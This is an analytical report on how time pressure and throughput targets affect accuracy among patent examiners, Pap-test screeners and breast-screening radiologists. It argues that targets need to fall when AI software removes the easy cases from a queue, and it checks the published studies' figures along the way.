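A 7-point fall in the average implies that the extra patents were much worse than the rest. Suppose an examiner grants 60 of every 100 applications at GS-7, and both foreign offices allow half, or 30. At GS-14 she grants 70, and they allow 43 per cent, again about 30. On these round numbers, none of the ten extra patents would have passed both offices. If the true fall is only 3 points, about three of the ten would have passed.

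This is a rough check, since inventions that people try to patent on three continents are not typical, and an applicant may drop a foreign application for commercial reasons. Later work by the same researchers also used legal challenges in the United States, according to the legal review site Jotwell, and the extra patents again seemed to involve more mistakes. Applicants rejected by hurried examiners were no more likely to appeal, so haste seems to have produced mainly wrongful grants. The formula for the moving dots treats both kinds of mistake alike, but an office's rules can make one kind far more common than the other.

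According to Jotwell, the researchers also estimate that more examination time would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in application and litigation costs.

### Whether promotion itself makes examiners lenient

Promotion brings higher pay and, near the top, less supervision, but both are poor explanations for the rise in grant rates. An examiner at GS-14 might grant more patents because she signs all her own decisions and nobody checks them first. But grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, when the formal rules on supervision did not change. Examiners get raises within a grade without losing any hours, yet their grant rates fell if they stayed there long enough. From her ninth year at GS-14, an examiner's rate was more than five percentage points lower than when she arrived.

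Supervisors might still informally become less strict after an examiner is promoted. But to produce the pattern in the data, they would also have to become stricter again over the following years, which seems unlikely. It seems more likely that examiners slowly learn to find good grounds for rejection in the hours they have, until a promotion cuts those hours again. The office also doesn't seem to have rewarded leniency, because the examiners who rose fastest were by disposition less inclined to grant patents.

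Wilson-deGrazia, who did much of the thesis research while working at the patent office, raises a more serious objection: senior examiners may have learned to negotiate. An examiner can call the applicant's lawyer before her first decision, agree on narrower claims, and grant the patent with a change called an examiner's amendment. In one case the two sides replaced "which may include" with "selected from", making an optional ingredient compulsory.

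Wilson-deGrazia and two co-authors studied 4.64 million applications that received a first decision between 2001 and 2017. Examiners granted 8.8 per cent of them immediately, about a quarter of those with an amendment. When the team counted the amended grants separately, immediate grants without an amendment no longer rose with experience, and among the grades they rose only at GS-14. An amendment narrowed the claims about as much as one formal rejection did, and with an amendment the process after the first decision took less than half as long. The journal version is *Examination incentives, learning, and patent office outcomes* (deGrazia, Pairolero and Teodorescu, 2021).

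This is a strong argument against treating every quick grant as careless. It is weaker against Frakes and Wasserman's findings, because they counted all grants, early or late. An amendment mostly speeds up a patent that would probably have been granted after one rejection, so it should change the date of many grants but have little effect on the total. Amendments also don't obviously explain why the European and Japanese offices allowed fewer of the patents that examiners granted after promotion.

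Wilson-deGrazia argues that first decisions are the better measure, partly because an examiner finishes some applications before a promotion and carries the rest into her new grade. The remaining applications may differ from those she has finished. Frakes and Wasserman had controlled for the time each application took, its technology and the type of applicant, which reduced the rise at GS-14 only from 18.6 points to 16.5.

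The thesis does show that cutting the hours per case can help in one way. An examiner with less time has more reason to call the lawyer, which may save everyone a round of letters.

### The last day of the fortnight

An examiner's time pressure also varies within each quota period. Frakes and Wasserman (2016), in *Procrastination in the Workplace*, found that examiners completed nearly half of their first decisions on the last day of a period. If they worked at an even pace across the fortnight's ten working days, they would complete about 10 per cent on that day.

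On those last days examiners granted fewer patents at the first decision. This can be reconciled with the results on promotion because a first rejection is provisional. The examiner gets credit towards her quota immediately and can study the application properly when the applicant replies. If she grants a patent in a hurry, she gets no second chance to examine it. The easiest choice under pressure therefore depends on whether she will see the case again.

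Examiners generally corrected these hasty rejections in later rounds, so the main harm was delay. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that this delay accounted for up to 17 per cent of the growth in the office's backlog.

Frakes and Wasserman blame procrastination for the bunching, partly because it increased as soon as examiners began to work from home. In *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives* (2024), however, they concede that some examiners may save the most borderline cases for the last day and reject them to gain more time. For those examiners, the difficulty of the cases would be causing the rush.

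In 2011 the patent office added bonuses based on the average number of days an examiner took to complete a review. The share of first decisions made on the last day soon fell by about half, and examiners no longer decided differently on that day. To measure the effect on accuracy, Frakes and Wasserman compared American decisions with European ones on the same inventions. They also compared GS-14 examiners with junior colleagues, who were less affected by the new bonuses because they had to wait for a supervisor's signature. Applications moved faster, and accuracy did not fall.

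The reform spread the work more evenly but did not give examiners more hours per application, so its results don't show whether they had enough time. The good result may also depend on the later rounds of review, which other kinds of cases may not get. If a rent reviewer guesses at a figure to meet her weekly target, the guess may go unchecked unless the claimant appeals.

### Hours that depend on the application

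In October 2019 the USPTO began to adjust examiners' hours to the individual application. According to the office, an examiner's time now depends on all the technologies the application covers, the number of claims, the length of the specification (the description of the invention) and the number of pages of earlier documents the applicant discloses. In Managing IP's *USPTO patent boss lays out big changes to exam times and routing*, the patents commissioner gives the example of extra time for an application with more than 20 claims. Examiners with the shortest allotments also began to receive more time that October, and the USPTO told the US Senate that it planned further increases a year later.

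A time allotment of this kind adjusts to the mix of cases. The rent office, for example, could allow four minutes for every file and 26 more for each hard one. If software then removed the easy files, the daily target would fall from 40 files to 14 without a new negotiation.

But the office has to recognise a hard file in advance, and it can most easily count things like jobs or pages. The couple in the shared flat might get only four minutes because their file is short.

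In another chapter of the thesis, Wilson-deGrazia finds that patent applications with short claims go through more rounds. A short claim usually sets fewer conditions and therefore covers more, which gives the examiner more to object to. Among applications that became patents, those with a main claim at the short end of the usual range had about 13 per cent more examiner decisions than those at the long end. The number of independent claims (those that stand on their own) made almost no difference. So the features that earn extra time are not always the ones that prolong a case. But the number of rounds doesn't fully measure the time a case takes, because a long description takes longer to read however few rounds follow.

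The office's account of the 2019 revision describes the method but includes no results for accuracy. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing how applications with slightly more and slightly fewer than 20 claims fared in Europe, before and after the change. If the extra time helped, patents with more than 20 claims should have become relatively more likely to succeed there.

### Higher targets since October 2025

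The office then raised its demands. Since 1 October 2025, an examiner has needed to reach 100 per cent of her production target for a "fully successful" rating, up from 95 per cent. For someone who had been doing the minimum, that means about 5 per cent more work in the same time. At GS-15 the position factor also rose, from 1.35 to 1.45, so the minimum increased by about 13 per cent:

1.45 / (1.35 × 0.95) ≈ 1.13

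Extra hours for individual applications also became harder to get. An examiner used to receive an additional hour when the applicant submitted ten pages of disclosures, but now she has to consider at least 50 references to get it. She also gets one hour for interviews with the applicant during each round of examination that the applicant pays for, and needs her supervisor's approval for more.

The USPTO slides also describe a cut in the credit for easier work. When another country's office has already found an application's claims allowable, the applicant can ask for faster treatment. Examiners now earn 1.5 counts for such an application instead of two. The reduction is reasonable, because American examiners grant these applications at the first decision about twice as often as others. By the same logic, an office that removed its easy cases would have to raise the credit for the rest.

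The office is trying to reduce a large backlog. Its director, Squires (2026), testified that the number of unexamined applications had fallen from almost 838,000 in January 2025 to 788,229 at the end of September 2025. The office's target for September 2026 was about 688,000.

Robertson (2025) reports in *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners' quality concerns grow* that some examiners expected patent quality to slip. Frakes and Wasserman's 2017 study gives a rough idea of how much. They estimated that doubling the hours per case would lower the grant rate by 9 to 24 percentage points. If smaller changes work in proportion, a 5 per cent cut in hours would raise the rate by roughly half a point to just over one point. Any one examiner would find that hard to notice, but across hundreds of thousands of applications it could mean thousands of extra patents.

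Stricter checking may prevent some errors. Supervisors now examine at least four of each examiner's decisions in depth every quarter, up from two, and briefly check all first decisions by senior examiners before these go out. Quality now counts for 40 per cent of an examiner's rating instead of 30, which gives it the same weight as production. But Frakes and Wasserman note that in 2015 the Commerce Department's inspector general concluded that the office's policies for reviewing examiners' decisions were largely ineffective.

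AI search tools could find the relevant documents in minutes, leaving an examiner more time to work out whether it would have been obvious to combine them. She won't have that extra time if the office cuts her hours per case by the amount saved.

### A queue that still has its easy applications

All the examiners in these studies handled both easy and hard applications, so they could save time on the easy ones and spend it on the hard ones, as the rent reviewers did before the software arrived. After promotion they had fewer hours to shift between applications, but they still received easy ones.

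If software settled the easy applications and the base hours stayed the same, examiners would be short of time even before a promotion cut their hours per case, so the 10-point rise in grant rates cannot be carried over to such a queue. Examiners might make many more mistakes because every search would be too short, or only a few more if most of the remaining applications were too ambiguous for extra searching to settle.

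## Pap-test screening: a daily limit that was doubled when machines took over the searching

Patent examiners got fewer hours per application when they were promoted, though their job stayed the same. In cervical screening, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, doubled the number of slides a person could examine in a day after machines took over much of the searching.

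For a Pap test, a laboratory puts cells from the cervix on a glass slide, and a screener (called a cytotechnologist or cytologist in the United States) looks for changes that could lead to cancer. The mildest abnormal result is "atypical cells", a borderline category. Low-grade and high-grade lesions are clearer changes, and high-grade ones are more likely to become cancer. The screener reports normal slides herself, usually about nine in ten or more, and passes the rest to a pathologist, a doctor who makes the final diagnosis.

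### Machines that search and machines that file

A screener working by hand must search the whole slide, because a few abnormal cells could be anywhere on it, and then judge what she finds. The ThinPrep Imaging System, which the FDA approved in 2003, does much of the searching. It scans the slide and picks out 22 small areas, called fields of view, based on features such as the size and staining of the cells' nuclei. An automated microscope then takes the screener to each field. If all 22 look normal, she can report the slide as negative. If anything looks suspicious, she reviews the entire slide manually. FocalPoint GS, a rival system approved in 2008, works similarly with 10 fields.

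Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart (2009), in *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology*, report that such systems cut the area a screener examines on a normal slide by about 70 per cent. They list less fatigue and more time for challenging cases among the benefits.

These systems remove an easy part of each case but leave every case in the queue. An older system, the FocalPoint Slide Profiler, removed whole cases, much as newer AI systems do with mammograms. It scored each slide from 0 to 1 for the likelihood of a serious abnormality. Laboratories could report the lowest-scoring slides, up to 25 per cent, as negative without anyone looking at them. As a check, the machine selected 15 per cent of qualifying slides for a person to examine.

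Filing a quarter of the slides changes the case mix only a little. If 6 slides in 100 are abnormal and the machine correctly files 25 normal ones, 6 of the remaining 75, or 8 per cent, are abnormal. The screener still spends most of her day on normal slides, unlike the rent reviewer, whose software takes every easy case.

### From 100 slides a day to 200

Federal rules under a 1988 law allow a screener to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over a working day of at least eight hours. In an eight-hour day, that allows 4.8 minutes per slide. The rule, quoted in Roberson (2012), describes the limit as "an absolute maximum" and forbids laboratories to use it as a performance target. Each laboratory must also set a personal limit for each screener, based on performance, and reassess it at least every six months. The figure of 100 came from expert opinion, according to *Cytology Workload Issues*,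 a presentation for the FDA (Gutierrez, 2016).

When the FDA approved the ThinPrep system, it set a limit of 200 slides a day, including the time for full manual reviews (CAP Today, *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*). The limit for FocalPoint GS was 170 (Birdsong, 2012, *Statement before the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee on Workload Recommendations*).

Both limits relied on trials the manufacturers ran before approval. Elsheikh (2015), a pathologist who chaired a professional task force on screening workloads, objects that no screener in those trials reached the high daily figures. The researchers had measured screening over shorter periods and scaled the results up to eight hours. The table uses figures Elsheikh presented to a federal advisory committee, and its last column reverses the scaling.

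| Trial result | Hours screened a day | Slides a day, scaled to 8 hours | Slides in the hours screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinPrep, fastest screener | 4.2 | 230 | 121 |
| ThinPrep, colleague at the same laboratory | 4.7 | 178 | 105 |
| ThinPrep, average of the slowest laboratory | 7.8 | 109 | 106 |
| FocalPoint GS, fastest screener | 4.8 | 172 | 103 |

The fastest screener therefore examined about 121 slides on an average day. The other 109 came from assuming she could have kept that pace for nearly four more hours. An even higher figure, 320, came from multiplying the best hourly rate of 40 slides by eight hours.

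The only laboratory in the table that screened for almost a full day was also the slowest. Its staff may have paced themselves for a longer day, or they may have been slower anyway. The trial had only eight screeners in four laboratories, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

At 200 slides a day, a screener has 144 seconds for each. Elsheikh estimates that the screener needs 48 seconds to handle and align the slide and 43 seconds for computer work, such as checking the patient's details and entering the result. That leaves 53 seconds for 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds per field. The trials had left out most of the computer work.

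Laboratories also disagreed about how to count a slide that had gone through both stages. In July 2010 the FDA settled this with a weighted count. Under the FDA's *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload*, a slide counts as 0.5 if the screener looks only at the machine's fields, 1 if she does only a full manual review, and 1.5 if she does both. The total must not exceed 100 units a day. She can reach 200 slides only if none of them needs a full review. If 20 per cent need one, the limit is 143 slides.

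The notice again warned laboratories not to treat the limit as a target. Many stayed far below it anyway. Birdsong cites a survey of 67 New York laboratories in which only three reported more than 90 slides a day.

### Three screeners asked to speed up

The most direct test of a faster pace took place at a laboratory in Indianapolis. In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) followed three screeners, with 2.5, 7.5 and 18.5 years of experience, through 9,667 slides over eight weeks. For the first three weeks the screeners worked at their usual speed with the ThinPrep system, and for the next three they went as fast as they felt was safe. In the last two weeks, each tried to meet a personal goal about 15 per cent above that pace. The researchers described this goal as an expectation and not a quota.

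The three had no other duties during the study and skipped the clerical checks that normally take about a minute per slide. Their colleagues rescreened every slide to find what the three had missed. The table compares the first phase with the last, using the paper's printed figures.

| Measure | Usual pace | Fastest pace |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per screener per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
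| Hours spent screening per day | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Slides with a full manual review | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 291 of 2,795 (10.4%) | 300 of 3,107 (printed as 8.3%) |
| Missed abnormalities, as a share of abnormal findings | 11 (3.8%) | 21 (7.0%) |

The screeners saved time by looking at the 22 fields faster and doing fewer full reviews. Elsheikh and colleagues think that most of the extra mistakes happened at the first stage, when a screener decides whether a slide needs a closer look. Elsheikh reports that in other studies, too, most of the missed slides had abnormal cells in at least one of the machine's fields, which the screener had overlooked or dismissed.

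A screener's default decision is to call a slide negative, because she is then done with it after 22 fields. Similarly, hurried patent examiners granted more patents because rejecting an application took more time.

### Errors in the paper's tables

The abstract reports that abnormal findings fell from 10.4 to 8.3 per cent, with a P-value below 0.001, meaning chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. But 300 out of 3,107 is 9.7 per cent, not 8.3. Another table lists each screener's findings in the last phase as 76, 82 and 109, which total 267, or 8.6 per cent.

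The strength of the evidence for a fall depends on the correction. With 300 abnormal findings, a standard test gives a P-value of about 0.33, so the fall could easily be chance. With 267, the P-value is about 0.02, which is still reasonable evidence. Neither count gives the printed P-value. The published tables do not show which count is right, and the printed percentages fit a total of about 3,600 slides better than 3,107.

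Missed abnormalities matter more to patients, and the paper reports a P-value of 0.08 for the change in them. If the correct total of abnormal findings is 267, misses rose to 7.9 per cent of that total and the P-value falls to about 0.04. Misses per thousand slides, which don't depend on the disputed total, rose from 3.9 to 6.8, with a P-value of about 0.14. Misses may well have become almost twice as common, but counts of 11 and 21 are too small to be sure.

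Elsheikh and colleagues also tripled both numbers, because earlier research suggested that rescreening catches only about 30 per cent of misses. This lowered the P-value to less than 0.01. The true numbers may have been about three times as high, but they found only 32 misses, and tripling that count does not provide as much evidence as finding 96 would.

At the faster pace, the share of women with borderline results (atypical cells) who tested positive for high-risk types of HPV rose from 47.6 to 58.6 per cent. HPV is the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancers, and Elsheikh and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the screeners had raised their threshold for flagging cells and were missing real abnormalities.

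Screeners reported about 32 borderline slides with the virus per thousand at the usual pace and 33 at the fastest, while borderline slides without it fell from about 35 per thousand to 24. If these printed counts are correct, hurried screeners mainly stopped flagging women who did not carry the virus, which would do much less harm than missing women who did. The colleagues' rescreening is therefore better evidence of a loss of accuracy than the fall in abnormal findings.

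The drop in full reviews does not depend on the disputed figures, and it is too large to be chance. A second study found the same pattern with FocalPoint GS. Elsheikh, one of its authors, reports that three screeners at another laboratory went from 77 to 114 slides a day. Their share of full reviews fell from 38 to 19 per cent, and abnormal findings fell from 15.5 to 10.5 per cent. The figures for missed abnormalities again contain an error, as the summary gives a rise from 1 to 6.9 per cent as an increase of 60 per cent.

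Together, the two studies make it likely that a pace above 100 slides a day leads screeners to look less carefully. They give only a rough idea of how many more abnormalities screeners miss, and they cover six people over a few weeks each.

### Faster work in fewer hours

The Indianapolis screeners' additional mistakes seem to have come more from haste, through the speed-accuracy trade-off, than from long hours. Their average screening time fell from 7.3 to 6.7 hours a day, and in the last phase they ran out of slides before their shifts ended. The paper's figures for slides per day and slides per hour imply that two of the three screened for somewhat longer than it states, but even on those figures the average stayed at about 7.3 hours.

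Haste may still have tired the screeners, since an hour with 16 slides is probably more tiring than an hour with 12. In interviews four days after the study, they said they had felt "mentally abused" and had needed frequent rests. They sometimes could not tell whether they remembered yeast from the current slide or from two slides earlier. They became unfriendly towards their colleagues and stopped asking them about difficult slides because it took too long. To separate the effects of haste and fatigue, researchers would have to compare early and late slides from the same fast days.

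The interviews also show how the screeners saved time. At their usual pace they glanced beyond the edges of the 22 fields, but they stopped doing this when they had to hurry. They also ignored subtle signs that would normally have led to a full review. Two used a timer to keep up the pace. The researchers had insisted there was no quota, but the screeners set one for themselves and felt guilty about putting speed before patients.

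All three said they could not work like this routinely. Their usual pace in the first phase, without clerical checks, had felt comfortable.

A pace that feels safe may not be safe, though. In the second phase, when screeners were told only to go as fast as felt safe, the fastest screener reported 8.2 per cent of slides as abnormal, down from 11.7 per cent in the first phase. But another screener's rate rose from 10.4 to 12.1 per cent over the same period. The slides may have differed between screeners, so one person's fall is weak evidence.

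### Giving suspicious slides more time

In 2011 the American Society of Cytopathology, a professional body, recommended a lower limit for image-guided screening. It kept the FDA's weights but asked laboratories to average no more than 70 units per screener a day. If a share f of the slides needs a full review in addition to the machine's fields, the average slide counts as 0.5 + f units, so the limit in slides is

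70 / (0.5 + f)

The table shows how this limit and the federal one change with the share of full reviews. The last two rows are hypothetical, since no ordinary screening laboratory has so many suspicious slides.

| Share with a full review | Society's limit (70 units) | Federal limit (100 units) |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 108 slides | 154 slides |
| 20% | 100 slides | 143 slides |
| 50% (illustration) | 70 slides | 100 slides |
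| 100% (illustration) | 47 slides | 67 slides |

Unlike a fixed number of slides, this limit adjusts when the mix of slides changes. If software removed every slide that did not need a full review, a screener who had been examining 100 slides a day would be limited to 47, without anyone having to negotiate a new target. The rent office could do the same by counting a hard file as seven or eight easy ones.

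By the FDA's count, the Indianapolis screeners went from about 66 units a day to 83, which is above the Society's limit but below the federal limit of 100. The federal limit assumes an eight-hour day, so it allows 12.5 units an hour. The screeners reached between 11 and 12.5, depending on which of the paper's figures for hours is right. Misses therefore seem to have increased at a pace that federal rules allow.

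The 70-unit limit is still partly a matter of judgement. Elsheikh describes a review that compared image-guided with manual screening across earlier studies. It found that the machine helped screeners detect more high-grade lesions at 60 to 103 slides a day, but not above that. The laboratories compared differed in many other ways, so the review cannot establish a precise limit.

The weights are also rough. Over seven hours of screening, 70 units allow three minutes for a slide reviewed by fields only and nine minutes for one given a full review. Gutierrez notes that the original trials never recorded the time for individual slides. If a machine forwarded only the most puzzling slides, nine minutes might be too little, because the weight of 1.5 is meant to cover all full reviews, including quick ones.

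Gutierrez proposed giving each screener personal weights, which software would update based on that screener's times over the previous two to four weeks. This would help a careful screener who needs longer. But if a screener began to hurry, the software would count each slide as less work and allow her more slides. Gutierrez suggested keeping the weights within a range based on the times of 102 screeners, which would limit this effect but not remove it.

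### A minimum share of full reviews

Any weighted count also gives screeners a reason to do fewer full reviews. If the share of slides fully reviewed falls from 20 to 10 per cent, the Society's limit rises from 100 slides to 117. The Society therefore said laboratories should fully review at least 15 per cent of slides or twice the percentage that are abnormal, whichever is greater.

The second part of this rule can become easier to meet when screeners rush and miss abnormalities. At the usual pace in Indianapolis, 10.4 per cent of slides were abnormal, so the minimum was 20.8 per cent. If missed abnormalities then lowered the rate to 8.6 per cent, the minimum would fall to 17.2 per cent. The screeners' actual share of 20.1 per cent would fall below the first minimum but meet the second. A laboratory could avoid this by using its abnormality rate from a period when screeners were not under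 pressure.

### Hours and breaks

The Society has separate rules to limit tiredness. Screeners should spend no more than seven hours on Pap slides in any 24-hour period, and an eight-hour day should include at least two paid 15-minute breaks and a half-hour lunch. Screeners must not use breaks for data entry or other laboratory work. For a four-hour shift, Elsheikh suggests one 15-minute break and a 15-minute lunch.

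Elsheikh cites earlier guidance that most screeners become less accurate after about four hours. If so, scaling up a pace from 4.2 hours to eight is especially risky, because it assumes that screeners are as accurate in the second half of the day as in the first. The evidence for the exact length of breaks is weaker than the evidence on pace, since neither study varied the breaks.

Separate rules make sense because an extra half-hour of rest leaves a screener less time for each slide if her target stays the same.

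### AI systems and the same half-slide

The FDA kept its count when it approved a newer kind of system in early 2024, the Genius Digital Diagnostics System from Hologic, which also makes the ThinPrep imager. The system photographs a slide holding between 5,000 and 100,000 cells. A neural network picks out 30 images of single cells or clusters and shows them in a gallery, with up to 30 more on request. The screener judges the case from the gallery, but she can also look at the rest of the digital image, or at the glass slide if she is still unsure.

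According to FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, each case counts as half a slide, which again allows 200 cases a day. A full review of the glass slide counts as one more slide.

The evidence for this limit includes data on 12 screeners, whose median review times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds per case. Slower screeners were no better at detecting abnormal cases, and the FDA concluded that review time had not affected accuracy. But this compares different people, and a skilled screener may be both fast and accurate. The comparison cannot show what would happen if the same screener had to speed up, which the Indianapolis study tested.

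The study also did not test a day of 200 cases, because the screeners were not working on it full-time. Medians understate the work in a full day, because some cases take much longer than others. One screener had a median of 104 seconds but took more than ten minutes on each of the slowest 5 per cent of cases. Routine work should go faster, though, because over a third of the study's cases were abnormal, far more than in ordinary screening.

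Reviewers detected 81.5 per cent of high-grade lesions and cancers with the system, compared with 77.9 per cent with the older imager and 74.0 per cent by hand. They also raised more false alarms. Specificity, the share of cases without high-grade lesions or cancer that they correctly identified as such, was 94.8 per cent with the system, 96.6 per cent with the older imager and 97.2 per cent by hand.

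These gains may be partly due to practice. Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024) reports that every team examined the slides first by hand, then with the older imager, and last with the AI system. At least two weeks separated the rounds, but the reviewers may still have remembered some unusual slides.

A randomised trial in China alternated sessions with and without help from a different AI system, so that the order was not fixed. According to ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance vs Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026), four non-expert readers detected 85.7 per cent of abnormalities with help and 71.3 per cent without it, and they were faster with help. This is good evidence that such systems can save time without losing accuracy, at least for less experienced readers, but it does not show how many cases a reader can safely review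 in a day.

### More cases for each screener and each pathologist

Two studies from a large laboratory in Dallas suggest how the saved time is used. In *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* (Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues, 2025), two pairs of screeners and pathologists reviewed 1,500 cases with both of Hologic's systems. The average case took 138 seconds with the older system and 70 with the new one. For abnormal cases, agreement with the original diagnosis rose from 76 per cent with the older system to 85 per cent with the new one, though the difference could be due to chance. For normal cases, it fell from 96 to 92 per cent.

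The screeners therefore flagged more cases. Pathologists had to review 247 with the new system, 61 per cent more than the 153 with the old one, although each review was shorter.

*Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* (Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) then compared the laboratory's records of 512,177 cases from before and after it adopted the AI system in August 2024. The average screener's daily caseload rose from 74.5 to 94.7, and the laboratory needed 8.1 screeners a day instead of 10.4. Both studies had co-authors who worked for Hologic.

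Among eight screeners with records throughout, daily numbers rose by an average of 53.5 per cent, but most of that came from four who were new to the job. Their numbers rose by 79 to 110 per cent, probably in part because they gained experience. The four established screeners increased theirs by 5 to 17 per cent, though their other duties, including manual checks of other people's slides, may have hidden some of the benefit.

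Abnormal results rose from 4.9 to 6.4 per cent of cases. Weatherhead and colleagues suggest that the laboratory was detecting more disease, but they did not check the results against biopsies, so some of the rise may be false alarms. There is no sign that the faster pace led screeners to dismiss more slides, as it seems to have done in Indianapolis. Even the busiest screener averaged only about 122 cases a day, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of screening 200 a day.

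The pathologists' work changed more. They mostly see slides that a screener has already found suspicious, so their queue is much closer to one with no easy cases. The average pathologist's reviews rose from 24.5 to 47.3 a day, and the study did not measure whether accuracy fell. These reviews may not take long. In the earlier experiment, a pathologist using the AI system spent 36 seconds on a case, and at that speed 47 cases would take less than half an hour. But routine work may be slower than an experiment, and pathologists also have other patients' samples to examine.

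Workload limits may not protect pathologists. New York's limit, for example, covers them only when they examine slides that nobody has evaluated before. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) sets it at 80 Pap slides a day, or up to 96 for an experienced and accurate screener with special approval. In August 2026 the department proposed raising it to 100 for everyone who spends eight hours examining slides. Someone who followed the Society's advice to stop after seven hours would then have a limit of 87.

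All these figures are maximums, but a company can easily use a maximum to market its product. Hologic instructs supervisors to set individual limits, but its website, *Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, advertises that counting a case as half a slide "increases workload potential".

### Laboratories that test for the virus first

In Britain, screening laboratories test each sample for HPV and examine the cells only if they find it, so most of the easy cases have already been removed. In July 2026 the Institute of Biomedical Science, a professional body, reported a model-based estimate that AI-assisted review could cut the time for examining and reporting slides by about 69 per cent (IBMS, 2026). The institute asks for independent trials in different laboratories before the health service adopts such systems widely. It hopes the saved time will go to complex cases, quality checks and training.

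A limit from ordinary American screening would not suit such a queue. Suppose a third of the slides are abnormal. The American Society's rule would then require a full review of at least two-thirds, and its limit would fall to

70 / (0.5 + 0.67) ≈ 60

slides a day, compared with 108 in a laboratory that fully reviews only 15 per cent. The Society wrote its rules for microscopes that show 22 or 10 fields, though, and an AI gallery might make the hard slides quicker to judge as well. British trials could find out by timing normal and abnormal slides separately.

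## Breast screening with AI: how much time is left when the normal scans are removed

Breast screening researchers have already timed normal scans separately from the rest. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women who attended 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. We can use its reading times to work out how a throughput target should change when software takes the easy cases.

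A screening scan, or mammogram, consists of four X-ray images, two of each breast. In Germany, two radiologists read every scan independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. About 6 in every 1,000 women in the study turned out to have cancer.

### A "normal" tag and a safety net

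The software, from the Berlin company Vara, scored each scan for how suspicious it looked. The least suspicious 56.7 per cent got a "normal" tag, which radiologists could see in their worklist before they opened the scan. They still had to read these scans. The software gave radiologists no guidance on most of the others. The most suspicious 1.5 per cent had a "safety net". If a radiologist judged one of these scans normal, an alert showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

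Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer. The AI group contained the 260,739 women whose scans at least one radiologist had read with it, and everyone else was in the control group. After adjusting for who read the scan and whether it had the tag, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. The rate with AI was 17.6 per cent higher (95 per cent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

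The team calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged "normal". Radiologists had found 20 cancers among these scans in the AI group, and these would have been missed. The detection rate would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than the control group's, and the recall rate 15 per cent lower. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom worked for Vara, describe leaving out the tagged scans as a 56.7 per cent reduction in workload. But that is the share of scans removed, and the tagged scans were quicker to read, so the reduction in reading time would have been smaller.

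### From 70 scans an hour to 54

Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on scans with the tag and 67 seconds on the others. The average for the whole queue was therefore

0.567 × 39 + 0.433 × 67 ≈ 51 seconds

or about 70 scans an hour. Without the normal scans, each one takes 67 seconds, and the pace falls to about 54 an hour. The number of scans drops by 57 per cent, but the reading time drops by only 43 per cent.

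If a manager keeps the target at 70 scans an hour, a radiologist has 51 seconds for scans that had been taking her 67, a cut of 24 per cent. This is a smaller increase in speed than the doubling at which radiologists missed more on CT scans, but she would have to keep up the faster pace for as long as the target stayed in place.

An office can reset any throughput target in the same way:

new target = old target × (old average time / new average time)

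If software removes all the easy cases, this becomes

new target = old target × (1 − p(1 − e/h))

where p is the share of easy cases, e is the time an easy case takes and h is the time a hard one takes. The target has to fall by the share p(1 − e/h). If it does not, each hard case loses exactly that share of its time. An earlier version of the European guidelines recommended reading 60 screening scans an hour, for example. With PRAIM's times and case mix, the equivalent for a queue without the normal scans would be about 46.

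The correction grows quickly when hard cases take much longer than easy ones. Suppose a bank's fraud desk has the same share of easy cases as PRAIM, but an easy alert takes one minute and a hard one takes ten. The average alert takes 4.9 minutes, so a reviewer gets through about 12 an hour. Software that removes the easy alerts cuts the total number of alerts by 57 per cent but saves only 12 per cent of the reviewer's time. Each remaining alert takes ten minutes, so her target should fall to 6 an hour. The table compares this desk with PRAIM and the imaginary rent office.

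| Queue | Easy cases | Time for an easy and a hard case | Fall in number of cases | Fall in working time | Cut needed in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | 57% | 39 and 67 seconds | 57% | 43% | 24% |
| Fraud desk (invented) | 57% | 1 and 10 minutes | 57% | 12% | 51% |
| Rent office (invented) | 75% | 4 and 30 minutes | 75% | 29% | 65% |

The target never has to fall by more than the share of cases the software removes, however slow the hard cases are. For PRAIM's mix of cases, that limit is 57 per cent.

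Staffing forecasts can overestimate the time AI saves if they ignore how quickly radiologists read normal scans. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* notes that software could take over up to half of screening mammograms and assumes that this would save half the time radiologists spend on them. With PRAIM's reading times, removing half the scans would save about 37 per cent of that time.

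### Why the right cut may not be 24 per cent

PRAIM has no reading times for radiologists who worked without AI, because the researchers had no technical way to record them. Tagging scans as normal may itself have made them quicker to read. Radiologists may look less carefully at a scan tagged "normal", and the AI viewer had a tab that showed only these scans, one after another, for faster reading.

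PRAIM's reading times of 67 and 39 seconds are averages from different scans, so they do not show how much time AI saved on any scan. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) instead describes them as a fall in the median reading time.

Evidence from Singapore suggests that the tag could greatly affect how far a target needs to fall. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, AI help saved radiologists an average of 18 seconds on scans without cancer and 11 on scans with it. If PRAIM's tag also saved 18 seconds, the normal scans would have taken 57 seconds each without it. A target set before the software arrived would then need to fall by only about 8 per cent, while one based on the pace of radiologists who already had the tag would still need to fall by 24 per cent. The 8 per cent is only a rough guide, because a far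 larger share of the Singapore scans showed cancer than in ordinary screening.
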